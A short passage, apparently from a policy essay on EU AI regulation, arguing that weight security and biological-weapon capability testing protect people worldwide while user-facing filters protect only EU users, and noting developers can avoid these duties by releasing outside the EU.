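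Some duties are hard to limit to one market, though. Securing a model's weights against theft protects people everywhere, and the results of testing whether it can help make biological weapons apply in every country. The EU therefore gets more protection from foreign misuse by requiring security and testing than by requiring filters for its own users. A developer can still avoid these duties by releasing the model only outside the EU.
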